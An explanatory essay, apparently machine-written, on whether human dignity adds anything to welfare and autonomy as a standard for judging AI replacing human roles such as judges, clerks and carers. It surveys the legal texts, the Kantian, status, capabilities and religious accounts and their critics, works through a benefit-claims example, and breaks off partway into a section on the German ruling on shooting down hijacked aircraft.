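# What human dignity adds as a standard for judging AI replacing human roles

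## What human dignity means in human rights law and philosophy

According to modern human rights law and much moral philosophy, human dignity is a worth or standing that every person has simply by being human and that others must respect. The idea has Roman, Christian and Enlightenment roots, but it became a leading legal term only after the Second World War, when drafters put it at the start of international declarations and national constitutions. Lawyers have since used it to argue against torture, squalid prisons, discrimination and starvation wages. More recently, critics of artificial intelligence have argued that some roles, including killing in war, judging, and caring for the old, should stay with humans because giving them to a machine offends the dignity of the people killed, judged or cared for.

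In a hypothetical case, two women plead guilty to similar burglaries in neighbouring courts. A human judge reads the first woman's file, listens to her lawyer and sentences her to three years. An AI system processes an equivalent file and equivalent submissions and gives the second woman the same sentence. The judge and the system make mistakes equally often, cost the same and take the same time. If the second woman has a complaint that the first lacks, it cannot be about the length of her sentence. Many people feel that she does have one, and that it concerns her dignity. Whether dignity is at stake here depends on what the word means, and lawyers and philosophers have given it several meanings that do not always lead to the same answer.

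### Dignity in the legal texts

The modern legal history of human dignity starts with the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948). Its preamble calls recognition of the "inherent dignity" and equal rights of all members of the human family the foundation of freedom, justice and peace. Article 1 begins "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights" and then describes human beings as having reason and conscience, which is the closest the Declaration comes to explaining dignity. Article 22 entitles everyone to the economic, social and cultural rights that are indispensable for dignity. Article 23 gives anyone who works a right to pay that provides worker and family with "an existence worthy of human dignity".

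The Declaration was not a treaty, but two treaties followed on 16 December 1966, the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Both preambles go beyond the Declaration by stating that the rights in the covenants "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person". The civil and political covenant also makes dignity part of a specific right. Article 10 obliges states to treat everyone they detain with humanity and with respect for their inherent dignity.

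Germany had by then written the idea into its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Article 1 begins "Human dignity shall be inviolable" (*unantastbar*, literally "untouchable") and makes respecting and protecting it the duty of every state authority. In the next paragraph the German people "therefore" acknowledge human rights, which makes dignity the premise for those rights. German constitutional judges regard the guarantee as absolute, so no competing interest can outweigh it. They often test for a violation with the object formula, asking whether the state has treated a person as a mere object of its action.

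The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights follows the German pattern and gives dignity the first article to itself. The drafters' official commentary, quoted in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 1*, describes dignity as both a fundamental right in itself and "the real basis of fundamental rights". Under this reading, nobody may use a Charter right to harm another person's dignity, and dignity must be respected even where the law restricts some other right. The commentary lacks the force of law, but the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2001 that a right to dignity is part of Union law. According to the legal scholar Vlad Neagoe's *Human Dignity as a Principle of Interpretation of European Union Law* (2025), EU lawyers can cite dignity as a founding value, a right, the basis of rights and a general principle of law.

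None of these texts defines dignity. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2009), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron found no canonical definition anywhere in the law. He cites the international lawyer Oscar Schachter, who searched the international instruments in 1983 and concluded that their drafters had left the meaning to intuition, which culture does much to shape. This vagueness harms the people dignity should protect. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Canada made the protection of "essential human dignity" the purpose of the country's constitutional ban on discrimination. Nine years later, in *R. v. Kapp*, the court stopped using dignity as a test. The judges called it "an abstract and subjective notion" and found that it had become an additional burden on people bringing equality claims.

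Critics have also found it muddled to treat dignity as both the ground of all rights and the content of some. The psychologist Steven Pinker complained in 2008 that writers on dignity tell us slavery is wrong because it takes a person's dignity away, and then tell us that nothing can take a person's dignity away. Waldron thinks careful thought resolves this puzzle. In a slave society, a man might be legally free and yet sit in chains because someone enslaved him by mistake. His condition is an outrage precisely because his status is that of a free man. People likewise use "dignity" both for a standing that everyone has and for the demand that others honour that standing. Dignity can also be both ground and content, as it is for a judge. A judge's office carries its own powers and responsibilities, and the law also protects it from insult by making contempt of court an offence. The ban on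 contempt protects a judge's dignity but is only part of what that dignity involves, and a ban on degrading treatment may relate to human dignity in much the same way.

Still, the texts do not all share one theory of dignity. The philosopher Stamatina Liosi (2017), in *Why Dignity is not the Foundation of Human Rights*, points out that the 1966 covenant derives rights from dignity, while Article 1 of the Declaration only places the two side by side. National constitutions vary even more, as FRA's collection shows. Poland's constitution treats the "inherent and inalienable dignity of the person" as the source of freedoms and rights. Italy's gives citizens "equal social dignity" and equality before the law. Finland's gives anyone who cannot obtain what a life of dignity requires a right to subsistence and care. These three clauses roughly correspond to three philosophical accounts of dignity: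 as an inner worth, as an equal rank, and as a set of conditions for living.

### The Kantian account

Immanuel Kant defined dignity by contrast with price in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He imagined a "kingdom of ends", a community of rational beings who together make the moral laws they live under, and said that everything in it has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent. Kant distinguished the market price of things that serve our needs from the "fancy price" of things that merely please our taste. Dignity belongs to what has no equivalent, which in Kant's view is morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality.

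In that passage, Kant wrote that skill and diligence in work have a market price, whereas keeping one's promises and being benevolent on principle have an inner worth. A firm that replaces a bookkeeper's skill with software therefore exchanges one thing with a price for another, and Kant says nothing in the passage against that. He did rule out treating the bookkeeper herself as exchangeable. People who quote "beyond price" against the replacement of workers tend to overlook this distinction, and they need a further argument to get from the worth of the person to the worth of the job.

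Kant grounds dignity in moral autonomy, the capacity of a rational being to bind itself by moral law that its own reason gives, instead of following its inclinations or someone else's orders. This is narrower than the everyday sense of autonomy, which includes choosing a holiday. A person with moral autonomy can recognise that she ought to keep a promise, and keep it for that reason, even when she would rather not. Kant extended the point to "every rational nature", so any being with moral autonomy would have dignity, whether or not it is human.

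This worth gives rise to a rule of conduct, the formula of humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because we use one another as means all day long. A taxi passenger uses the driver as a means of getting home, but the driver has freely agreed to the trip for his own reasons. Kant's example of treating someone merely as a means is a borrower who promises to repay money but does not intend to. Kant argued that the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment, because the scheme works only while the lender is unaware of it.

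Kant's readers disagree over what "cannot possibly agree" means. On one reading, the test is whether the other person actually consented, so a Kantian will nearly always reach the same verdict as someone who simply cares about consent. On another, which Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard have defended, the test is whether the person had the chance to accept or refuse, and deception and coercion wrong people by taking that chance away. This reading adds more to a simple concern for consent, because people sometimes agree to arrangements they never had a real opportunity to refuse.

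In the later *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant applied the rule to courts, arguing that a judge must never punish a person merely as a means to some other good, whether society's or the offender's own. If either of the two burglars gets an extra year purely to frighten other people, the court has used her, whether a judge or a program added the year, because the test concerns the reasons for a sentence. The test therefore seems to give the same result for both women. A Kantian who sees a difference between their cases has to find it in the relation between the person sentenced and the judge or program that sentences her.

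There is also an old difficulty about whether newborn babies and people in the last stages of dementia have this worth, since they cannot make moral law. Kantians usually answer that dignity attaches to a capacity that belongs to human beings as a kind, or that a baby will develop and a person with dementia once exercised. Critics reply that dignity then depends on membership of the species instead of moral autonomy.

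### The status account

Waldron admires Kant's idea of a worth beyond price but doubts that "dignity" is the right name for it. Kant's word was *Würde*, which is closer to "worth", and worth and status call for different responses. The right response to something valuable is to protect it, treasure it and perhaps produce more of it, while the right response to a person of high standing is to respect and defer to them. Waldron also notes that, for Kant, respect is owed first to the moral capacity inside a person, which is not quite the same as the person.

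Waldron begins from law and from the older sense of the word. Roman *dignitas* was the honour and deference due to an office or rank, and for centuries English lawyers spoke of the dignity of kings, bishops, earls and even holders of doctorates. Waldron hypothesizes that democracies kept the idea of rank but levelled it up, and now try to give every human being something of the standing once reserved for nobles. He takes the image from the classicist Gregory Vlastos, who compared modern society to a caste society with a single, very high caste.

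A debt case from 1606 illustrates how a privilege of rank became a right for everyone. Officers stopped the coach of Isabel, Countess of Rutland, in Cheapside, arrested her over a debt of a thousand pounds, and held her for seven or eight days until she paid. The Star Chamber found the arrest unlawful, partly out of regard for her dignity as a peer of the realm. A commoner had no such protection. Courts now protect every debtor as they protected her, and Article 11 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to imprison anyone merely for being unable to fulfil a contract.

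For Waldron, the universal rank consists mostly of things a person can do and demand. She bears rights, she can insist that others take her into account, and nobody needs to speak for her unless she wants them to. He finds this rank built into the way law ordinarily works. Legal systems leave people to apply rules to themselves, and often to work out what the rules require, as when a driver in fog must decide what speed is reasonable. When officials have to decide, the people concerned get a hearing, where they present evidence, answer the other side, and put their own view to a tribunal that must respond to their arguments in its reasons. Deciding a person's case therefore differs from deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house", because the person has a point of view that the court must consider.

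Waldron adds the legal ethicist David Luban's argument about why people have lawyers. A court that gagged a litigant would be treating her story as beneath contempt. But many people are inarticulate, frightened or ignorant of the law, so permission to speak is worth little to them, and they need a lawyer for the court to hear them. The status account is therefore more than symbolic, since it can require a state to spend money. A hearing can also serve its purpose when an intermediary on the litigant's side speaks for her.

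The most obvious difficulty is that a rank seems to need somebody beneath it. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that "status" implies higher and lower, so a scheme in which everyone holds the same rank may no longer be a scheme of status at all. Waldron could answer in two ways. First, the lower places need not have human beings in them. Christian writers long ranked humanity as a whole above the animals and below the angels, with everyone equal within that rank. Second, a rank is high because of the rights and powers that come with it, and these can be shared by everyone. A vote is still a share in government when millions of people have one, and castle-like security at home is no less secure because the neighbours enjoy it too. The second answer is better, but if only the rights and powers matter, then the talk of dukes and countesses is just a vivid way of conveying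 how seriously to take them, and someone who already takes them seriously can do without it.

A second, more fundamental criticism comes from Liosi, who argues that the law can withhold any status it confers. If a legal system gave full standing only to men, then on a purely legal account women's rights in that country would have no basis. She makes the same objection to "legal citizenship", Waldron's suggested name for the universal rank. Refugees, stateless people and the subjects of dictatorships are not citizens in the relevant sense, yet human rights are supposed to belong to them too. She concludes that the law here rests on a moral idea and cannot replace it.

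Part of this objection can be answered from the treaties. In the covenant on civil and political rights, the UN General Assembly extended protections to every individual within a state's territory, citizen or not, and included a right to be recognized everywhere as a person before the law. For states that fall short, Waldron argues that legal practices embody a kind of promise, so a country that breaks it can be condemned by its own standards, just as a person can who breaks her word. This argument works well against hypocritical governments but much less well against a government that never made the promise. In that case, Liosi seems right that one has to look outside the law to explain why the government ought to have made it.

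The two accounts may be closer than either side allows, as a distinction drawn by the philosopher Stephen Darwall in 1977 helps to show. Darwall separated appraisal respect, the esteem we give people for their merits, from recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to some fact about a person when we deliberate and letting that fact limit what we do. A judge may despise a burglar and still owe her a hearing. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic suggests that the relevant fact could be a person's inherent worth, which would connect worth and respect without relying on the idea of noble rank. Recognition respect also differs from social dignity, the respect a person actually receives and feels in dealings with others, because people are still owed recognition respect when nobody gives it to them.

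### The capabilities account

Kant based dignity on reason, and Waldron's account relies heavily on people's ability to speak up and control how they present themselves. In 1995 Pope John Paul II objected to this tendency to equate dignity with the ability to communicate in words, because it leaves out the dying and anyone else who depends wholly on others. Using an idea from John Locke, Waldron replies that children are not born in the full state of equality but are born *to* it, like heirs to a title. This works for most infants but is much less convincing for someone whose disability means she will never reach that state.

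In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum rejects Kant's split between a rational self that has dignity and an animal body that does not. In her view, human beings are animals who are born helpless, fall ill, grow old and need one another throughout their lives, and reasoning is one of the things they do as animals. Need and vulnerability are part of human dignity, so a person who requires care is owed respect without first having to overcome that need.

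On this view, respecting dignity means making sure that people have certain real opportunities, which Nussbaum, building on the economist Amartya Sen, calls capabilities. A capability is something a person is actually able to do or be. It differs from what she in fact does. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but the first could eat and the second could not, and only the second has lost a capability. Nussbaum's list has ten entries:

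- life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including safety from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions, including being able to love and grieve
- practical reason, the ability to form and revise a plan of life
- affiliation, or living with others on terms of respect
- relations with other species and the natural world
- play
- control over one's surroundings, both political and material

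Nussbaum sets a threshold for each of the ten capabilities on her list, and a life that falls below it is not, in her phrase, worthy of human dignity. Governments owe everyone at least the threshold level of all ten. The capabilities are separate goods, so a state cannot make up for a lack of political voice by providing more food. She largely leaves each country to set the exact thresholds through its own constitutional and democratic process, which keeps the list adaptable but makes it less precise.

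Two entries are more relevant to questions about machines than their names suggest. Affiliation includes having the social basis of self-respect and freedom from humiliation, so this account covers much of what the status account does. Control over one's surroundings includes being able to work *as a human being*, using one's practical reason and having relationships of mutual recognition with other workers. Someone who draws a full salary for obeying a stream of automated prompts might fall short on that entry without losing any income.

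A persistent objection to Nussbaum's capability threshold concerns people who cannot reach it whatever help they get. If a life without a certain level of practical reason is unworthy of human dignity, the theory can seem to imply that a woman with a profound cognitive disability leads an unworthy life, or lacks dignity herself. Nussbaum keeps a single list of capabilities for everybody and answers that the threshold measures what a society owes a person, not the person's worth. Where someone cannot exercise a capability alone, the state should bring her as close as possible and let a guardian act for her in the rest, even in matters like voting. This answers the charge that the theory demeans disabled people, but it only partly resolves the problem in the theory's structure. A duty to get someone over a line she cannot cross must really be a duty to do something else, and the list alone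 does not settle how much that duty requires.

### The religious account

For much of the history of the idea, everyone was thought to have this worth because God made human beings in his image. The Catholic Church still teaches this. Because the view doesn't depend on a person's abilities, it covers infants, the dying and the profoundly disabled without making exceptions for them. The Church also applies it to economic life. In language close to Kant's, the Second Vatican Council condemned working conditions in which people are "mere instruments of gain" as an insult to human dignity.

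Pope Leo XIV, in paragraphs 50 to 53 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), distinguishes four senses of dignity: moral, social, existential and ontological. The Vatican's doctrinal office used the same four in its 2024 declaration *Dignitas Infinita*. According to the declaration, ontological dignity belongs to a person merely because she exists and God has willed, created and loved her, and nobody can lose it. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, so a torturer damages his own. Social dignity, in this Catholic usage, concerns the conditions in which people live, and extreme poverty harms it. It differs from the respect a person receives in daily dealings, though the two often occur together. Existential dignity concerns whether someone can experience her own life as worth living, which illness, addiction or violence at home may make very hard.

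The scheme handles Pinker's puzzle much as the example of the free man in chains does, by separating the dignity that nobody can take away from the kinds that other people can damage. It is also useful to people who don't share its theology, because they can fairly ask a critic who says that a machine "violates dignity" which of the four kinds she means. No chatbot or sentencing program can remove ontological dignity, so if one violates dignity, it must be by damaging one of the other three kinds, or because the people who use it act as though others lacked ontological dignity.

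Liosi objects that a foundation for everybody's rights cannot rest on a religious belief that atheists and followers of many other faiths do not hold. She adds that the Catholic reading, which counts embryos from conception, conflicts with reproductive rights that other people regard as settled. She would base human rights on duties instead of dignity. The drafters of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, who came from every region and from very different legal and cultural backgrounds, kept dignity but did not tie it to a religion. Their text mentions reason and conscience but not God. They probably found it easier to agree on a word that each tradition could interpret in its own way than on a definition. The Canadian judges later found the lack of a definition hard to work with.

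### Welfare, autonomy and what each account looks for

Dignity has to compete with simpler standards for judging whether a machine should take over a human role. Someone who uses the welfare framing judges a practice by how well or badly it makes people's lives go. For sentencing, that means counting wrongful convictions, needless months in prison, crimes prevented, delay, expense, and distress, including any humiliation the second burglar feels at having had no human in front of her. Someone who uses the autonomy framing judges a practice by whether people control their own lives and consent to what others do to them. (Autonomy here has its everyday sense, not Kant's moral sense.) In the burglar's case, that depends on whether she knew that software would decide and whether she had a real option to choose a human instead. Skeptics such as the bioethicist Ruth Macklin think that dignity adds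 nothing to questions of this kind.

Those who disagree will focus on different things, depending on their account of dignity. A Kantian asks what the people who deployed the machine were using the other person for. A company that lets a lonely customer believe its chatbot is human so that he keeps paying has done roughly what Kant's borrower did by falsely promising to repay a loan, because the customer cannot agree to a scheme that depends on his not understanding it. If the same program were honestly labeled, any objection to it would need other grounds.

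A defender of the status account judges a procedure by whether the person could give her own version of events, whether she received a reply that addressed it, and whether everyone was treated the same way. If people with money could pay for a human judge while everyone else went before software, the arrangement would closely resemble the old system of separate laws for nobles and commoners, even if the software were just as accurate. The status account can also support using a machine. A human judge who spends five minutes on each case does little listening, so a system with unlimited time to take in each defendant's story might serve the defendant's standing better in that one respect.

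Applying Nussbaum's list means checking all ten entries for each person affected, and the results would probably be mixed. A lifting robot in a nursing home may improve a frail man's health and spare him the embarrassment of being handled by strangers, but if the home then cuts its staff, he may go all day without a conversation. Under Nussbaum's account, the gains cannot offset the loss. It is debatable, though, whether this is a distinct idea of dignity or a more careful version of the other two framings, with welfare divided into ten parts and each part defined as an opportunity.

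Recognition respect raises a question for all of these, because it means giving weight to a person *in deliberation*, which requires someone to deliberate. If an AI system does not deliberate in the relevant sense, any such respect for the second burglar must come from the people who designed the system, chose its limits and decided to put it in a courtroom before they had heard of her. That may be too little to count as recognition respect. But legislators do something similar when they write sentencing laws for people they will never meet, and few people who are uneasy about the machine would say that every such law is an affront to the people it governs.

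## Whether dignity adds anything to welfare and autonomy, and how to test it

Ruth Macklin argued in a 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial, "Dignity is a useless concept", that medical ethicists could delete the word without losing any content. A chapter in *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008) recounts her argument. The President's Council on Bioethics, a White House advisory panel, compiled that volume partly in response to her. At worst, Macklin thought, people use "dignity" as a slogan when they have no argument. In other cases, they could use a more exact term. Those who ask for death with dignity mostly mean that patients should make their own decisions about life support, which is a demand for autonomy. Elsewhere "dignity" means confidentiality between doctor and patient, or a ban on abuse.

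Respect for autonomy can indeed justify many of the judgments people make in the name of dignity. The rule against experimenting on people without their informed consent is enough to condemn the Nazi doctors and the American researchers at Tuskegee who withheld treatment from poor black men with syphilis. But removing the word "dignity" sometimes changes the judgment. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* (2016), a comparison of England and France, identifies two notions of dignity in those debates: respect for a patient's autonomy, and respect for a humanity that she can neither lose nor diminish. Someone who holds the second notion may oppose a death that the patient has freely chosen. Macklin's translation of dignity as respect for autonomy fits the first notion, but it would support the patient's choice in such a case.

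### Wrongs that consent and welfare may miss

If dignity were only autonomy, a man who freely sold himself into slavery would suffer no offence to his dignity, and neither would someone in dire poverty whom nobody had coerced. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* (2014) uses these examples against Macklin, and adds that only some libertarians would accept the result. The examples are good objections to replacing dignity with autonomy alone, but weaker objections to replacing it with autonomy and welfare together, since poverty makes people's lives worse and slavery usually does too.

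People who have no autonomy are a harder test. *Dignity as recognition respect* (Ryan, 2026) discusses three British infants, Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, who had severe and irreversible brain damage. Judges allowed doctors to end life support so that each child could die with dignity, although none of them could make choices and doctors thought it unlikely that they were conscious. Ryan argues that treating someone with dignity means showing them recognition respect, which Ryan extends to people who cannot reason or choose and combines with reverence for the individual.

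The three cases do not separate dignity from welfare very well, because the doctors could not rule out pain and expected no benefit from treatment. Ryan concedes that ordinary moral reasoning might reach the same verdicts, and that the account supplies no decision procedure. Ryan also mentions the poor treatment of people in a permanent vegetative state, which separates the two better. Suppose two orderlies pose an unconscious patient for joke photographs and then delete them. She feels nothing, has no relatives, and will never wake. Most people would still say the orderlies wronged *her*. A skeptic can appeal to the wishes she had before her illness, or to the risk that the orderlies will become callous towards other patients. But she may never have thought about such a thing, and the risk to other patients would explain a wrong to them rather than to her.

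Conscious adults can also be treated with contempt while their choices are respected. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, summarises an argument by the philosopher Linda Barclay that hospital staff often treat patients as social inferiors, and that respect for autonomy is therefore "not coextensive" with treating people with dignity. A doctor might obtain a homeless man's consent to every procedure while sneering at him throughout. Under the welfare framing, the sneering counts as a harm only if it hurts him. But the doctor's conduct is no better if years of contempt have hardened the man so that he no longer notices.

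Philosophers call wrongs of this kind expressive, because they lie in what an act conveys about a person's standing. Feeling undignified is too broad a test for them. *A human right to assisted dying?* (2025) describes the physician Jonathan Mann's list of dignity violations, which includes rape, a doctor who avoids eye contact, and clapping at the wrong moment in a concert. Autonomy already explains what is wrong with rape, and nobody wrongs the person who claps too early. Whether dignity adds anything depends on cases like the doctor who avoids eye contact.

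A philosopher can recognize expressive wrongs such as humiliation without appealing to dignity. In *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), Andrea Sangiovanni rejects the idea that an inherent worth explains human equality. He starts instead from what is wrong with treating people as inferiors, which he argues is a form of cruelty that attacks people's sense of who they are by exploiting their vulnerability. When a machine takes a human role, we should therefore ask whether any wrong remains after accounting for welfare and consent and, if so, whether "dignity" is the best name for it.

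### Whether dignity is subjective and ends arguments

Steven Pinker's 2008 New Republic essay *The Stupidity of Dignity* attacks the President's Council volume. He argues that ideas of dignity vary with time and place, that people readily give up dignity, as when they agree to a colonoscopy or an airport search, and that rulers use it as an excuse for repression. To show how the ideas vary, he cites Victorians who hiked in starched collars and a French king who supposedly roasted to death because he thought it beneath him to move his own throne away from the fire. Pinker sees dignity as a perception that cues such as composure and cleanliness trigger in an onlooker. He concedes that patients can fairly complain about hospital gowns that open at the back, and that degrading people can make onlookers crueller to them. But he explains both concerns in terms of autonomy, since patients want decent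 gowns and regimes degrade people by force.

Most of Pinker's examples concern bearing, or social dignity. Nobody thinks that a patient loses her human rights during a colonoscopy, and he himself says that respect for the person is what ultimately matters, which is close to what defenders of human dignity mean. But he is right that people put up with many indignities for good reasons. Anyone who objects to a machine because it is impersonal or embarrassing has to explain why the same complaint does not rule out airport searches.

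The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, in *Instrumentalisierung und Menschenwürde*, raises a different worry, that "human dignity" acts as a "conversation stopper". He argues that invoking it sounds like a final verdict and makes asking for reasons seem almost indecent, which is convenient for people who have a strong aversion but no good argument for it. The Deutsches Institut für Menschenrechte (2008), Germany's national human rights institute, quotes a similar charge from Malte Hossenfelder, who says that opponents of some biotechnology research fall back on dignity when they run short of arguments.

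Birnbacher keeps the concept of dignity as a core of five rights: freedom from humiliation, a minimum of freedom to act and decide, help in undeserved need, a minimum quality of life in the sense of freedom from suffering, and protection against being seriously used for other people's ends without consent. He thinks these rights can be practically absolute only because each guarantees a bare minimum.

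People also sometimes invoke dignity to stop the conversation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls it a "debate stopper" that people use to rule out any justification for treating someone as a mere means. *Dignity* (2023), a chapter by Bernd Carsten Stahl and two co-authors, describes a German case in which police threatened a kidnapper to make him reveal where he had hidden an eleven-year-old boy. The police had about as good a reason as anyone could have, although the boy was already dead. The court still ruled against them in 2004, and the judge said that nobody may be made into "an object, a bundle of fear".

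We can apply a rule against threatening prisoners without weighing reasons for exceptions because people argued for the rule at length beforehand. No one has yet shown by comparable argument that software must never read a benefit claim. Stahl and his co-authors accordingly let dignity override other values in extreme cases such as torture and slavery, but treat it as "an equal among equals" in most disputes about AI.

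### Dignity as a proxy in AI ethics

Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) apply these complaints to AI in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, an opinion article in the journal *Patterns*. They point out that the EU's AI Act uses "dignity" six times without defining it. Writers have appealed to dignity both for and against care robots for the elderly. Similarly, some defend sex robots as a way of respecting the sexual lives of disabled people, while others attack them as an affront to the dignity of women. Rueda and colleagues suspect that in such debates the word often stands in for equality, non-discrimination, autonomy or the avoidance of harm, and they would prefer people to give the concrete reason.

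Pinker's puzzle about slavery also arises in their article, since a weapon or a program cannot damage a worth that nobody can lose. Their charitable answer is that people who speak of a violation mean that someone ignored a person's dignity and treated her *as if* she had none. Critics of AI must then say whether it was the program that did so, if it is capable of it, or the people who built or used it.

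When both sides of a dispute use a word, that is weak evidence against it, because both sides of most political disputes also appeal to freedom and fairness. Rueda and colleagues acknowledge that the same thing can happen to other ethical principles. The 2014 critique of Macklin adds that replacing a general concept with more specific ones would eliminate rights as easily as dignity, and Bentham and Marx did want to do without rights. Brian Patrick Green, in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* (2025), thinks people should deal with a complicated word by adding a qualifier that specifies which sense they mean. He also says that dignity serves a political purpose in human rights law by helping to prevent atrocities, so anyone who would remove it ought to have a tested replacement. That is a reason to keep dignity in the Universal Declaration, but it does not help decide whether a particular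 machine wrongs a particular person.

Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics* that neither autonomy nor equality can substitute for dignity. They compare dignity to socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and occupation but can't be replaced by any one of them. They ask writers to specify which kind of dignity they mean, and whether they are concerned with a designer's intentions or a user's experience. They accept that other goals may sometimes outrank dignity.

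On this comparison, two people with the same income, education and occupation have the same socioeconomic status. Likewise, if dignity consists of autonomy, fairness and similar ingredients, two arrangements that match on every ingredient cannot differ in dignity. Dignity would then be a useful summary that adds nothing to its ingredients. Someone who thinks that violating dignity is a further wrong should be able to point to two arrangements that match on every ingredient, only one of which involves that wrong.

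### The matched comparison

One such case is that of two burglars who each get three years, one from a judge and the other from an AI system. The same kind of matched comparison can be made for any role.

The first step is to describe the role exactly and compare the machine with the person who would really do the job. Critics often compare a typical machine with an ideal human, such as a nurse who is never in a hurry.

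The test must also hold outcomes equal, so the human and the machine must make the same mistakes about the same kinds of people, at the same cost and speed, and cause the same distress. If people find the machine more upsetting, that is a real objection, but the welfare framing already covers it.

The test should then hold consent equal, so that the people affected have the same information and the same chance to refuse whether a human or an AI does the job. Where nobody can refuse, as in a criminal court, that must be true in both cases. Some dignity complaints are still possible when consent is equal, because they are directed at the person who consents. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), for example, argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that chatbot users can fail to respect themselves.

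The next step is to change only who fills the role and state any remaining objection without using the word "dignity". Many complaints then disappear. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped school exams, education authorities used algorithms to predict students' grades from past performance and averages. Ulgen, in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, objects that this reduced individual students to "mere statistics" and that the grades were biased and unfair. The complaint about bias concerns outcomes. A committee working out the same averages by hand would have reduced the students in the same way, so the fault lay in grading people by averages, whoever did the arithmetic.

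If an objection survives, two checks follow. One is whether a rival reason explains it as well. There are four obvious candidates:

- accountability, if nobody has to answer for the decision
- fairness, if some people get a worse procedure than others
- reciprocity, if the decider could never be subject to a similar decision
- democratic legitimacy, if no elected body authorised the change

One way to test a rival explanation is to supply what is missing and see whether the objection goes away. If people are no longer uneasy once a named official answers for the machine's decisions, the problem was a lack of accountability.

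The other check is whether the objection also rules out practices that nearly everyone accepts. Employers and armies use people as means, as a taxi passenger uses the driver. Birnbacher adds that even involuntary use is not always wrong, since German law permits harmless medical trials on small children. The objection "it treats people as a means" therefore rules out far too much unless the critic narrows it. Failing this check doesn't refute an objection, because nearly everyone once accepted imprisoning debtors, but the critic must then either narrow the objection or defend its wider consequences.

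### A worked example: benefit claims

Suppose a welfare office receives 10,000 disability claims a year, 7,000 from people who qualify and 3,000 from people who don't. Clerks decide from forms and medical reports and get 4% of each group wrong, so they refuse 280 people who qualify and pay 120 who don't. The office is considering software that would make the same number of mistakes of each kind, take the same time and cost the same. Claimants can't choose whether a clerk or the software decides their claim. Under either system they can add a statement in their own words, get written reasons, and appeal to a tribunal that corrects 210 of the 280 wrong refusals. The other 70 people don't get money the law entitles them to.

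The clerks and the software can make the same number of errors but distribute them differently. Suppose 700 of the qualifying claimants have rare illnesses. The clerks wrongly refuse 28 of them, the same 4% rate as for everyone else. The software wrongly refuses 200 of them and only 80 of the other 6,300. The total is still 280, but a person with a rare illness now faces a 29% chance of a wrong refusal, against roughly 1% for others. She has a strong complaint of unfairness, but she would have the same complaint about a clerk who made the same pattern of errors. So the comparison has to match error rates within each group, as well as the total.

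Suppose it does, and suppose a senior official takes responsibility for the software under a law that parliament has passed. A claimant might still say, "I described what it is like to be unable to dress myself, and nobody took it in." A lack of accountability does not explain this complaint, because the official now answers for the result. A lack of reciprocity may explain part of it, since a clerk, unlike the software, could one day fall ill and file a claim of her own. To test that, the office could let disabled people write the rules that the software applies. If the claimant still objects, it is probably because no person attended to her account of her life, as a defender of recognition respect would naturally say.

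The second check narrows the complaint. The same office may calculate pensions by computer from birth dates and payment records, and few pensioners feel wronged. So the objection cannot be to every automatic decision about a person. It might apply only where the decision depends on her own account of herself, but then it also applies to clerks who score her form from a points table without thinking about what she wrote. A defender can accept that such clerks wrong her too. In that case, replacing them with software takes nothing from her, and the dignity objection applies only to replacing clerks who do think about what she wrote.

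A matched comparison can show that something remains once welfare and consent are equal, but not how much that should count when they differ. Suppose engineers in the example halve the software's wrong refusals to 140 and the tribunal still corrects three-quarters of them. Then 35 people a year go without their money instead of 70. Anyone who wants to keep the clerks must argue that a human reading justifies leaving 35 more people a year without support. Those 35 could appeal to dignity themselves, because a disabled person with no income may fall below Nussbaum's threshold.

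The choice of what counts as an "outcome" can also settle the matter too early. If a friend's letter of condolence and a program's letter have the same words and give the same comfort, the comparison treats their outcomes as equal. But the bereaved person also wanted her friend to have written it. Someone who counts this as part of the outcome will say that the two letters never matched, while someone who does not will find that a wrong or a disappointment remains. This problem is especially likely to arise in roles such as care and friendship, and hardly arises in deciding a pension.

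People's reactions to the imagined case are uncertain evidence too, because even when told the software is as accurate as the clerks, they may still picture the faulty systems they have dealt with. The comparison also covers only one role at a time. If software decides a claimant's benefits, she may still see a doctor, a teacher and a tax officer who listen to her. If software took over all of those roles, she might never deal with a person in authority, and comparing each role separately would not reveal that loss.

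## The German ruling on hijacked aircraft and the rules for driverless cars

People who object to a machine usually offer dignity as one reason among several, but in Germany dignity is binding law and has overridden a very strong welfare argument. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, holding that the state may not kill innocent passengers even to save many more people on the ground. In 2017 a commission chaired by a former judge of the same court applied this idea to driverless cars, whose makers may have to decide in advance whom a car should hit.

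### What the statute allowed and why it fell

German politicians wanted the statute after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a scare in Frankfurt in January 2003, when an armed man seized a small plane, circled over the banking district and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank. Police evacuated the area. The man, who was confused and acting alone, landed without harming anyone.

The Aviation Security Act followed in January 2005. Section 14(3) let the armed forces use direct force against an aircraft if someone evidently meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. Fighter pilots first had to observe the plane, try to warn and redirect it, and then try milder measures such as forcing it to land or firing warning shots. Only the defence minister or a deputy could then order them to shoot. Six people who often flew challenged the clause, arguing that it let the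 state deliberately kill the victims of a crime.

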